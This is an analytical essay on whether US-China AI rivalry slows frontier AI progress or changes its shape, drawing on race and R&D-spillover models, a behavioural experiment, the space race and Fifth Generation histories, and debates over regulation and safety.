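# Great-power rivalry over AI: whether it slows progress or only changes its shape

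## The question and the terms it turns on

Great-power rivalry over artificial intelligence (AI) is the contest between the United States and China to build and use the most capable AI systems. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history by the AI news outlet Transformer, begins in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment used to make them. The White House opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance. By mid-2026 the two presidents had nevertheless agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation*, a commentary in People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper.

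Does great-power rivalry slow the progress of AI, or does it only change what kind of progress there is? Rivalry adds effort, because governments spend more and politicians who fear the other country resist rules that might delay their own companies. But AI research developed through published papers, freely downloadable models, imported chips and people who move between countries, and rivalry gives governments a reason to stop these exchanges. We can't tell which effect is larger from the idea of rivalry alone.

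A *race* is a contest in which each side's reward depends on being ahead of the other, so each adjusts its pace to the other's. *Speed* is how soon the world's most capable systems, the frontier, reach a given level of capability, regardless of which country builds them. American controls that hold Chinese laboratories back by a year would therefore not slow the frontier if American laboratories carried on as before.

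*Shape* covers what the effort goes into and how people organise it. Effort can go into making systems more capable or making them safer, and into building frontier models or putting AI to wide use in factories and hospitals. People can publish their work or keep it secret, and they can collaborate or duplicate each other's work.

*Exchange* is the movement of findings, people, chips and model access between rival countries. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives an example of exchange in both directions. The Chinese company DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Llama, which the American company Meta had released for anyone to download, and Meta then reportedly assembled teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it. *Mutual understanding* is accurate knowledge of a rival's capabilities, aims and safety practice, and of what the rival believes about one's own side.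 Two governments can understand each other well and remain enemies. Heavy trade between them doesn't prevent them from badly misjudging each other.

### Arms races, technology races and the dispute over the word

People often call the contest an arms race, a term with a fairly strict meaning in security studies. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as simultaneous, abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic factors. Wallace treated real growth of 4 to 5 percent a year as normal. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25 percent. The naval contest between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a standard example.

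In Scharre's account, military AI did not come close to meeting Wallace's test. Bloomberg Government estimated American defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and described an "adoption competition" between military organisations. Transformer, which must be using a narrower count, reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That growth is well above Wallace's threshold, but his test applies to military spending as a whole, and AI is too small a part of the total to change it much.

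A technology race is a contest to reach something new first. EA Forum's short reference entry *Technology race* notes that writers also call this an "arms race". *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) distinguishes the two. In a quantitative arms race, states accumulate weapons while the level of technology stays the same, and the main dangers are war and wasted money. In a qualitative race, states try to be first with a new technology, and the work itself can cause a disaster, as when a Soviet biological weapons laboratory caused an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. States have more control over this danger than over the outbreak of war, because each decides how much performance to give up for safety. Frontier AI fits the description of a qualitative race better, because private companies do most of the spending and little of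 it goes to weapons. Even Scharre allowed that countries may well be in a technology race.

People disagree about whether "race" describes the relationship at all. Much of the American government says it does. *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, opens with clips of cabinet members Scott Bessent, who wants to preserve a substantial American lead, and Doug Burgum, who says the country cannot lose "the AI arms race". Arbel and Tokson quote the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that in military AI "speed wins", along with Republican and Democratic senators who warn of falling behind China. Some outside Washington also see a race. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, because the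 best models, the most computing power and the concentration of talent affect which of them leads the world. Späth thinks other states can get sufficient AI without building frontier models, so they are in a different contest.

Both guests on the Brookings podcast reject the label. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, thinks it hides the difference between two strategies. American laboratories pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any mental task a person can, while Chinese policy is to put AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, agrees that the label oversimplifies, but he calls it mostly an after-the-fact justification of policy in the United States and something more "baked into the dynamic" in China.

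Whether the United States and China are racing is contested. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it far from clear that they are, and see only Washington promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger argument, that a race needs two competitors trying to win and the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies. Chinese policy lends this some support. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's main statement of national AI strategy, does not mention AGI, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led attempt to build AGI would require.

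Public documents may not reveal every aim, and Chinese state media do not always play down the contest. In November 2026, the Global Times article *Calling China-US AI competition ‘water-skiing’ is mere self-deception* rejected the image of China as a water-skier behind an American speedboat and described the competition as more intense than Washington admits.

A separate objection to calling the contest a race is that it has no clear finish line. In 2019, Pascal and Hwang, in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, asked what exactly the two countries were racing toward. Arbel and Tokson contrast AI with the race to the Moon, which ended with the first landing. They can see no lasting way to win a military AI race short of conquering the rival, crippling its ability to do research or frightening it into permanent submission. The economist Jason Furman also sees no finish line but still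 calls it a race. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Who’ll Win AI Race?*, he says that the two countries will therefore be "constantly racing". *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* divides the contest into several races, in which being first with AGI may not be decisive. In November 2026, in the week that Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, Liu and Widder were still asking, in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, how real the race was.

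Much of this disagreement goes away if a race is defined as a rivalry in which each side changes its pace because of the other. Two firms can race in this sense for decades without a finish line or a shared prize. There are signs that the United States and China are both adjusting in this way. American officials cite China when they limit regulation and build power stations, and Chan traces part of China's drive for a self-sufficient chip industry to American export controls. But the adjustment is uneven. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. So the two countries are in a race, but they respond to each other less than political speeches suggest. Arbel and Tokson worry that such speeches could make them respond more strongly, since each side's investment looks to the other like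 proof of hostile intent.

### Slower than what?

A claim that rivalry slows AI needs an alternative to compare the actual race with, and there are at least three. In the first, the same two rivals keep their ambitions and budgets but let findings, people, chips and model access cross the border. In the second, the same rivals are under a common limit on how fast either may go. In the third, one power develops AI without the other.

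Suppose two countries both want an AI system that can run a drug-development programme from start to finish. With open exchange they would have it in six years, and under a common limit they would have it in ten. Instead they cut each other off, spend more, and unknowingly repeat each other's failed experiments, and they get it in seven. In this example, rivalry is a year slower than open exchange but three years faster than the limit, so people who say it slows AI and people who say it speeds AI up could both be right.

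*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a formal estimate of the effect of a common limit. It models three laboratories that each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. It then measures the time from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months if the laboratories race and 69 months under a common limit set to serve their joint interest.

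Gan assumes the 18 months, taking the figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The result shows how much slower the laboratories would jointly prefer to go if the scenario were right, including its 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. It cannot show that competition makes laboratories fast, because Gan sets the strength of the competition so that they choose the research share that matches the 18 months, 50 percent.

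The size of the gap also depends on how drastic the rule is. In Gan's model computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do, and research output rises only with the square root of the computing power behind it. At these settings, the arrival time *T* in months for a research share *x* follows from

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^1.5 − 1).

Halving *x*, the share of computing power, from 50 to 25 percent delays arrival only from 18 months to 22.1. Delaying it to 69 months requires cutting *x* to about 0.06 percent. A common limit that low would be nearly a halt, and milder limits would delay arrival far less. Whether rivals could agree on any limit depends partly on whether each would hold back if it expected the other to (a trust dilemma) or would race regardless (a prisoner's dilemma).

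Open exchange is a complicated baseline because it can both speed research and slow it. Laboratories have less work to do when they don't have to rediscover what a rival already knows, but they may also have less reason to hurry. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, each would bear the full danger that its own work adds, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that real releases fall well short of this because they come late and laboratories keep some of their work private. Still, anyone who says that losing open exchange slows a race has to show that the extra work slows research more than the extra motive to hurry speeds it up.

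Without China, the United States would still have a race among its own laboratories, which Chan describes as trying to beat one another to AGI. Gan finds that each added laboratory makes the others race harder, provided that the number of laboratories does not affect the industry's total danger at a given research share. China's departure would therefore remove some pressure but leave plenty, and it would also take away Chinese findings and engineers.

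### The argument in five premises

The case for a slower race that is no safer has five premises:

1. Rivalry cuts exchange between the two countries.
2. The lost exchange slows research more than the added effort speeds it up.
3. The same suspicion makes each side underinvest in understanding the other.
4. Better understanding would make the race safer.
5. Neither side spends the time gained on safety.

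If all five hold, rivalry delays advanced AI and the delay does no good. But each can fail independently. If added effort outweighs lost exchange, the race is both fast and poorly understood, which is worse. If laboratories use a delay to make their systems safer, rivalry has done some unintended good.

No single author defends the whole chain. Xiao comes closest in *Beyond the AI Race*, a short paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing. Xiao argues that talk of a race reduces transparency, makes sharing information politically sensitive and leads to duplicated effort, and that a technological landscape split in two would "slow innovation". People's Daily similarly argues that cooperation across borders speeds up AI and that American limits on investment, chips and cloud computing obstruct it. The newspaper has an obvious interest in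 presenting those limits as self-defeating. Chan, who has no such interest and wants the United States to keep its lead in some areas, also warns that separating research and talent too crudely could backfire on the Americans.

None of them weighs the loss against the added effort, so the second premise is the least defended of the five. The first premise also needs qualifying. Chan observes that many American developers use Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, while Chinese developers like Claude, the model from the American company Anthropic, which is tightening access. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see in AI the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons.

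Most of the testimony on understanding concerns American views of China. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, tells Transformer that policymakers risk working from an increasingly unrealistic picture of China's priorities. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks many of them mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. This testimony is good evidence of misunderstanding but weaker evidence of underinvestment in studying China, since a government can study a rival hard and still get it wrong.

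Xiao gives the most concrete reason to think that better understanding between rivals would improve safety. When an AI system malfunctions, a suspicious rival may mistake the failure for an attack, and technical exchanges and a channel for reporting incidents would make that mistake less likely. Edelman has the same fear about a downed aircraft if AI was involved. Knowledge of a rival's capabilities has more mixed effects. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically to win. Open information lowers the overall risk except where a small lead in performance almost entirely determines the outcome.

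Many writers warn that a race leads to neglect of safety, but their warnings don't quite fit the argument. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to draw resources away from alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Arbel and Tokson fear that it gives laboratories an excuse to skimp on tests. All of them, however, picture a hurried race, with *less* time for safety. To cite them in support, a defender of the five premises must add that laboratories which neglect safety when research moves fast will also neglect it when a shortage of chips or ideas slows them down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would object for a different reason. In an essay that Qian quotes, he wants the democracies' lead kept as large as possible because it gives them "breathing room" to slow down.

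### Two rival views

One alternative is that rivalry changes the form of AI progress but not its speed. On this view, American companies set the pace at the frontier and would move about as fast without China. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), attributes innovation in AI to the profit motive and treats revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of it. Chan cites estimates that American spending on data centres and computing will reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027, and attributes that spending to the laboratories' race with one another. Chinese models are some months behind the frontier, and rivalry steers their developers, who are short of chips, toward what Chan calls "other axes of progress", including efficiency, wide adoption and robots.

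Chan also believes that chip controls slow Chinese laboratories in the near term. This is compatible with the view that rivalry changes the shape of AI progress but not its speed, as long as speed means how fast the frontier advances. The view's weak point is that a change in shape can also affect speed. A cheaper training method that Chinese engineers develop under pressure is useful to an American laboratory with far more chips, and Meta evidently thought DeepSeek's methods were worth reconstructing.

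The other possibility is that competition speeds everything up. Hegseth and the AI Action Plan both take a version of this view and welcome the acceleration. Arbel and Tokson deplore racing, but they better explain how it could speed progress. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and disclosed little about how it worked. But the release showed that the approach worked at scale, which researchers had only speculated about, and so gave competitors a confirmed target. Four months later DeepSeek had mastered the same approach and released R1. If the most valuable finding is that the leader succeeded, a government can stop papers and engineers from crossing its borders and still help its rival advance. Arbel and Tokson do allow exceptions. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the finest chips have lasted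 for decades, because they rest on industrial capacity, heavy investment and manufacturing know-how that a product launch doesn't give away.

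## Why rivals may work faster

A company with no competitor can weigh the drawbacks of hurrying against the value of finishing sooner. Competition adds another reason to hurry, because a company that finishes second can lose the prize. And if hurrying is dangerous, the company bears only part of the danger, since an accident would also harm its rivals and the public.

Economists first studied the pressure to arrive early in patent races, where the first inventor takes the whole reward. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury imagines firms that each make one investment in research at the start. A larger investment gives a firm a higher success rate *h*, its chance per year of making the discovery if nobody has made it yet. If the rivals' rates add up to *a*, the interest rate is *r* and the prize is worth *V*, the firm can expect

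*V* × *h* / (*h* + *a* + *r*)

before it subtracts its investment. Part of what a firm gains by raising *h* comes out of its rivals' chances of winning, so the firms together spend more than a single owner of all of them would. As more firms join, the discovery comes sooner on average, though each firm invests less because it is less likely to win. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde showed in 1980 that the drop in each firm's investment depends on how firms pay. If they pay for research as they go and can stop once somebody succeeds, a crowded race makes each of them spend faster. AI laboratories pay in both ways, because they build data centres in advance and run experiments every day.

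*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race between two competitors who need several successes to finish and can see each other's position. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work hardest when they are close. A competitor that falls far behind is unlikely to gain enough from more effort to justify it, so it eases off, and then the leader can ease off too. On this theory, rivalry speeds up competitors much more when they are close than when they are far apart.

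### A model of three racing laboratories

These patent-race models leave out accidents. Gan includes them in the model that gives 18 months for a race and 69 months under a common rule. That model has three laboratories in one domestic industry and no foreign rival.

A laboratory that holds back gives safety research time to catch up. A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories wipes out the stakes of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps its ordinary business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth three times as much as that business. Finishing early improves the odds of winning, but a laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other still wins only 55 percent of the time.

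Gan then asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. Danger here means cumulative hazard, which is roughly a probability when it is small. Under a common rule, one of the three laboratories wins the prize whatever pace they agree on, so delay only postpones profits, and a reduction of 0.25 percent makes up for that. A racing laboratory requires 8.3 percent. It bears only a third of the total loss from its own accidents, which triples the required reduction to 0.75 percent. The delay also lowers its odds of winning the prize, which adds another 7.5 percentage points.

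The table shows what happens when one pressure or both disappear. The figure of 37 months follows from Gan's formula for arrival times.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| They race, but each bears the full danger of its own work | 3.1% | about 37 | 33% |
| Each sets its own pace, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
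| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The share of the gap between 75 and 6 percent that comes from the contest for the prize depends on which of two pressures Gan removes first. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls to 12 percent, so the contest seems to explain 91 percent of the gap. If Gan first makes each laboratory bear the full danger of its own work, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that explains only 39 percent. The results differ because the two pressures multiply each other. A racing laboratory weighs its gain from speed against a third of the damage, so the prize has three times the weight in its decision that it would have if the laboratory had to count all the damage. The average over the two orders is 65 percent.

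Gan's assumptions of 18 months and a 75 percent risk come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, as do the number of companies and the fall in risk to 40 percent under strict safety rules. Gan also assumes the size of the prize, an interest rate of 3 percent a year and the share of computing power that goes to safety.

The results depend heavily on some of the inputs. The race would take 29 months if a head start counted for half as much as Gan assumes, and under 15 months if it counted for twice as much. Lowering the risk at full speed from 75 to 25 percent reduces the contest's average share of the gap from 65 to 44 percent. If the full-speed period lasted less than about 13 months, no value of a head start would make laboratories settle on the 50 percent share. The finding that a contest and a shared danger make each other worse is more robust, because it comes from the structure of the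 model rather than from these numbers.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Nvidia is the leading maker of AI chips, and the other five companies develop frontier models.

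Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to keep an internal team to check that the monitoring works. It also agreed to bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee make sure problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026), it sets no penalties and does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

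In Gan's model the accord does not slow the race, because each laboratory still chooses how much computing power to put into capability research and gains as much from hurrying as before. Better safety work even encourages more speed, because it lowers the danger. Suppose audits led every company to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent. Racing laboratories would then raise the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking the computing power from their customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if the same safety effort came with a common limit on speed.

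A promise by one company to go slowly would not do much either. If one of the three cut its research to the level of the common rule, the other two would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would still be 57 percent. Writing the accord's four measures into law would make them binding but still let each company set its own pace.

The model leaves out one way the accord might cause delays. A company that finds a serious fault in an AI model may have to stop and fix it, and an outside auditor may find faults the company missed. How often this happens will depend on how strict the auditors are, which the accord does not specify.

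### An experiment with paid players

Gan's laboratories calculate their interests exactly, which people seldom do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online to play a simplified race, in 172 pairs. Each player ran a company and in every round chose either Safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units of play money, worth £2.

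Unsafe choices exposed only the winner to a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. For a winner who always chose Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Players chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time after the first round. The group facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose it as often as the group facing 60 percent, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting the data, that players would be more careful at the higher risk. A separate test of each player's appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

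The main findings need confirming because they come from analyses that the researchers added after these predictions failed. The opponent's last move mattered most. In a roughly level race, a player who had last chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each full step a player was behind the opponent was associated with about 34 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe, enough to turn an even chance into 57 percent. The result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first choice (*p* = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead somewhat more likely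 to choose it again.

Harris and Vickers would expect laggards to give up, but some in this game gambled instead, probably because of the payments. Unsafe development paid more in every round and only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose had no reason to be careful. A laboratory that has fallen behind, by contrast, usually has to spend more to go faster. The design also limits what the experiment can show about AI. Every player had a rival, so we can't tell whether people would take fewer risks alone. And a setback hurt only the player who caused it, so the experiment tests whether a prize tempts people to take risks, but not whether they neglect a danger they share with others.

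### The space race and the Fifth Generation

The Moon landing is the usual example of rivalry speeding up progress. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and American astronauts walked on the Moon less than twelve years later. In 1966, near the peak of the effort, NASA accounted for more than 4 percent of US federal spending. Congress probably would not have approved that much without a Soviet competitor.

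Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley, in *Moonshot* (2023), measure the effect of space race spending on American manufacturing. Places that win government contracts may be ones that would have grown anyway, so a simple comparison would mislead. Kantor and Whalley therefore use the rivalry to isolate spending that came as a windfall. The contracts raised output, employment and investment in space-related industries, but a dollar spent on the Moon programme stimulated the economy about as much as a dollar of ordinary government spending. The rivalry got the United States to the Moon quickly, but without the exceptional wider benefits that people often credit to the space race.

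The rivalry between the United States and Japan over AI in the 1980s went worse. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that would reason by logic and understand ordinary language. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned Americans that Japan could take the lead in computing. That same year the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which it spent about $1 billion over the next decade. Its goals included a self-driving military vehicle and an automated assistant for fighter pilots.

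Japan spent roughly $400 million and built working prototypes, but industry hardly used them because ordinary commercial computers had become so fast and cheap. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the American programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), describes real advances in computer hardware but not the machine intelligence DARPA had promised.

Fear of a rival led governments to spend more in both the 1960s and the 1980s. Engineers in 1961 knew roughly what a Moon rocket required, but nobody in 1982 knew how to make a machine understand language. Money can speed up work much more reliably when the method is already known. Frontier AI in 2026 is closer to the Moon rocket, because laboratories have methods that keep improving as they add computing power. Making such systems reliably safe may be more like the language problem that Japan's Fifth Generation project faced, and extra spending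 on it might not bring an answer any sooner.

### Which rivalry does the pushing?

The United States is in two AI contests, one among its own companies and one with China, and the first is closer. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If competitors work hardest when they are nearly equal, an American laboratory faces more immediate pressure from its American rivals than from Chinese ones. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, goes further and argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead.

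Several people who disagree about much else also blame commercial competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues against letting Amodei or his industry regulate themselves, and says the worst outcomes will come from companies racing for market share and investors' money. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic contributes to the problem because its own race to superintelligence pushes other companies to race.

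In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. Anthropic probably saw six weeks as a large sacrifice because it was thinking of its nearest competitors, but it still delayed, which a simple racing model would not predict.

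Fear of China has more effect on whether the United States would accept a common limit. In a CBS interview reported in Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026), Amodei said the hardest dilemma was what to do if Western companies slow down but China or other countries refuse. He said AI's military uses make it very tempting to seek an advantage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he proposes slower development on the condition that it does not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. Trump rejects a slowdown altogether, arguing that the country must not lose its lead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

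One of Gan's results suggests how much this fear could matter. If a common rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best such rule lets the laboratories finish in 30 months, rather than 69 without the cap, and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent rather than 6. Gan does not derive the 12-month cap from China, but it matches the upper end of the American lead Amodei describes. Suppose the United States would slow down only while it stayed ahead, and China did not slow down at all. Racing among American companies would then eliminate 51 months of possible delay, and fear of China would rule out 39 of those months even if the companies were ready to cooperate. On those assumptions, the race among the companies sets the pace, and fear of China keeps the government from slowing it much.

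China might slow down without agreeing to. *America First*, an article in the newsletter mtslive, suggests that if Chinese laboratories improve largely by training on the output of American models, slower American progress would slow them too. The United States could then slow progress at the frontier by itself and keep its lead. The article calls this speculation and supports it mostly with social-media posts and one researcher's rough estimate. It also says that Chinese laboratories pioneered techniques that American ones now depend on, which makes it unlikely that the Chinese laboratories would stop when the American ones did.

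### Race talk and regulation

American companies also use the fear of China to get what they want from Washington, so commercial and national rivalry are hard to separate. Transformer traces the habit to at least 2017, when Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones. In its comments on the 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it as a reason to build data centres faster and loosen copyright rules on training data.

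The clearest case is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, so we can't tell how much the warning about China influenced him. A year later the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to back candidates who favour the industry's agenda. Appeals to the race with China do not always succeed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but the ban never became law.

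In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. Abiri argues that this belief makes sense only if the speed gained produces a lasting lead, regulation slows innovation substantially, and getting ahead without safeguards makes the country more secure.

Abiri finds all three false. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a lead gained through deregulation would soon disappear. Studies of environmental rules have generally found small effects on competitiveness, and sometimes more innovation. Weaker safeguards also make it easier for hostile groups to use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, whichever country built it. If both governments deregulate for fear of each other, they become more exposed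 to such attacks without either gaining a lasting lead.

If Abiri is right that good rules slow innovation only a little, then race talk that defeats those rules speeds AI up only a little. But environmental rules are a loose guide to AI rules. A car company can comply by selling a cleaner car, while some proposed AI rules are meant to make companies wait. Amodei wants Congress to require a pause of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may be used to help build its successor. If race talk defeated such a rule, frontier AI would advance faster.

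People who fear China reply that a warning can be useful to a company and still be true. Transformer concedes that some who give it are sincere. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that China is second only to the United States in AI, is the country most likely to overtake it, and has an autocratic government that already runs "a high-tech surveillance state". His November essay, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

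Karpf points out that Amodei has a commercial interest in the outcome, since Anthropic is currently ahead. But unlike the lobbyists, Amodei wants independent safety tests and government power to block a dangerous model, as well as the pause. Someone can therefore take the Chinese threat seriously and still favour regulation. Transformer stresses that China has no official plan to build AGI, but this answers only part of his worry. A government that wants AI mainly for its factories can also use it for surveillance or war once its companies have built it.

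## How lost exchange can slow research

Research goes faster when people can build on what others have found. An engineer who reads how another laboratory trained its model can start from that method instead of inventing it. Reading about failures keeps people from spending months on an idea that others have already tried and dropped. People who change employers or countries bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as how to tell early that a expensive training run is going wrong. Outsiders also catch errors that the original team has stopped noticing, although this benefit is hard to measure because a mistake that nobody catches leaves no record.

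Whether lost exchange slows research depends partly on how much harder people work once the exchange stops. If everyone worked only as hard as before, losing it would slow research. But a laboratory that can't borrow from its rival has to do more of the work itself, and it gains more from that work because the rival can no longer copy the results.

### A model of research with spillovers

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) analyses this trade-off for two firms that sell the same product. Each firm first decides how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers a firm's own unit cost, and a fraction β of it, the spillover, also lowers the other firm's unit cost without payment. β ranges from 0, where neither firm benefits from the other's research, to 1, where each benefits from it as much as from its own.

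Let *x* be each firm's own research effort. When both make the same effort, each firm's unit cost falls by (1 + β)*x*, which is a measure of its progress. An effort of *x* costs γ*x*²/2, so research becomes more expensive the more of it a firm does. The price of the product starts at *a* and falls by *b* for every unit the two firms sell, and each unit costs *A* to make before any research. If each firm makes its best choice given what the other does, its effort is

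*x* = (*a* − *A*)(2 − β) / [4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

A firm has less reason to do research when much of the benefit spills over to its competitor, because the research also makes the competitor's product cheaper to make. The competitor then sells more, which pushes down the price for both. When the spillover is small, research lets a firm take sales from its competitor, so each firm does more research.

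The table gives an example in which *a* − *A* is 10, *b* is 1 and γ is 2.

| Spillover β | Each firm's own effort | Each firm's progress | Each firm's research bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 8.16 |
| 0.2 | 2.63 | 3.16 | 6.93 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 3.33 | 4.94 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.16 | 3.08 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 2.86 | 2.04 |

The effect of losing exchange depends on how much of it there was to begin with. If a political quarrel cuts the spillover from 0.8 to 0.2, both firms work harder, and their extra effort exactly replaces what they used to learn from each other. Progress stays at 3.16, but each firm spends more than twice as much to achieve it. If the spillover instead falls from 0.5 to 0, effort rises by 29 percent but progress falls by 14 percent, from 3.33 to 2.86.

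Progress peaks at a spillover of one half whatever the other numbers are, because (2 − β)(1 + β) is largest there. Progress also varies much less than effort does. It differs by only 17 percent between the slowest and fastest rows of the table, while research in the top row costs four times as much as in the bottom row. In this example, lost exchange wastes money more than it delays research.

In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, the result changes if the firms plan their research together while still competing for customers. At a spillover of 0.8, joint planning raises progress from 3.16 to 5.63, because each firm takes into account how its research benefits the other. At a spillover of 0.2, it lowers progress to 1.90, because much of each firm's research only takes sales from its partner, so the partners choose to spend less on it. The United States and China have never planned their AI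 research together, so rivalry hasn't taken this benefit away, but it does make such planning harder to start.

Nobody knows how large the spillover is between American and Chinese AI laboratories, but d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) list some factors that determine it. Spillover is higher for general research than for work on a specific product, for standardised products than for distinctive ones, and between partners who communicate well than between strangers. By these criteria it was probably high when the leading laboratories published most of their methods, and it has fallen as they have become more secretive. Further closure would mainly add expense if the spillover is still above one half, but would also slow progress if it is already below that.

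### From firms to states

A government may want its rival to make less progress, which a firm in this model never wants for its own sake. The government may accept slower research at home if its rival's research slows even more. A model of profit-seeking firms is therefore of little use in predicting how much exchange governments will choose to cut.

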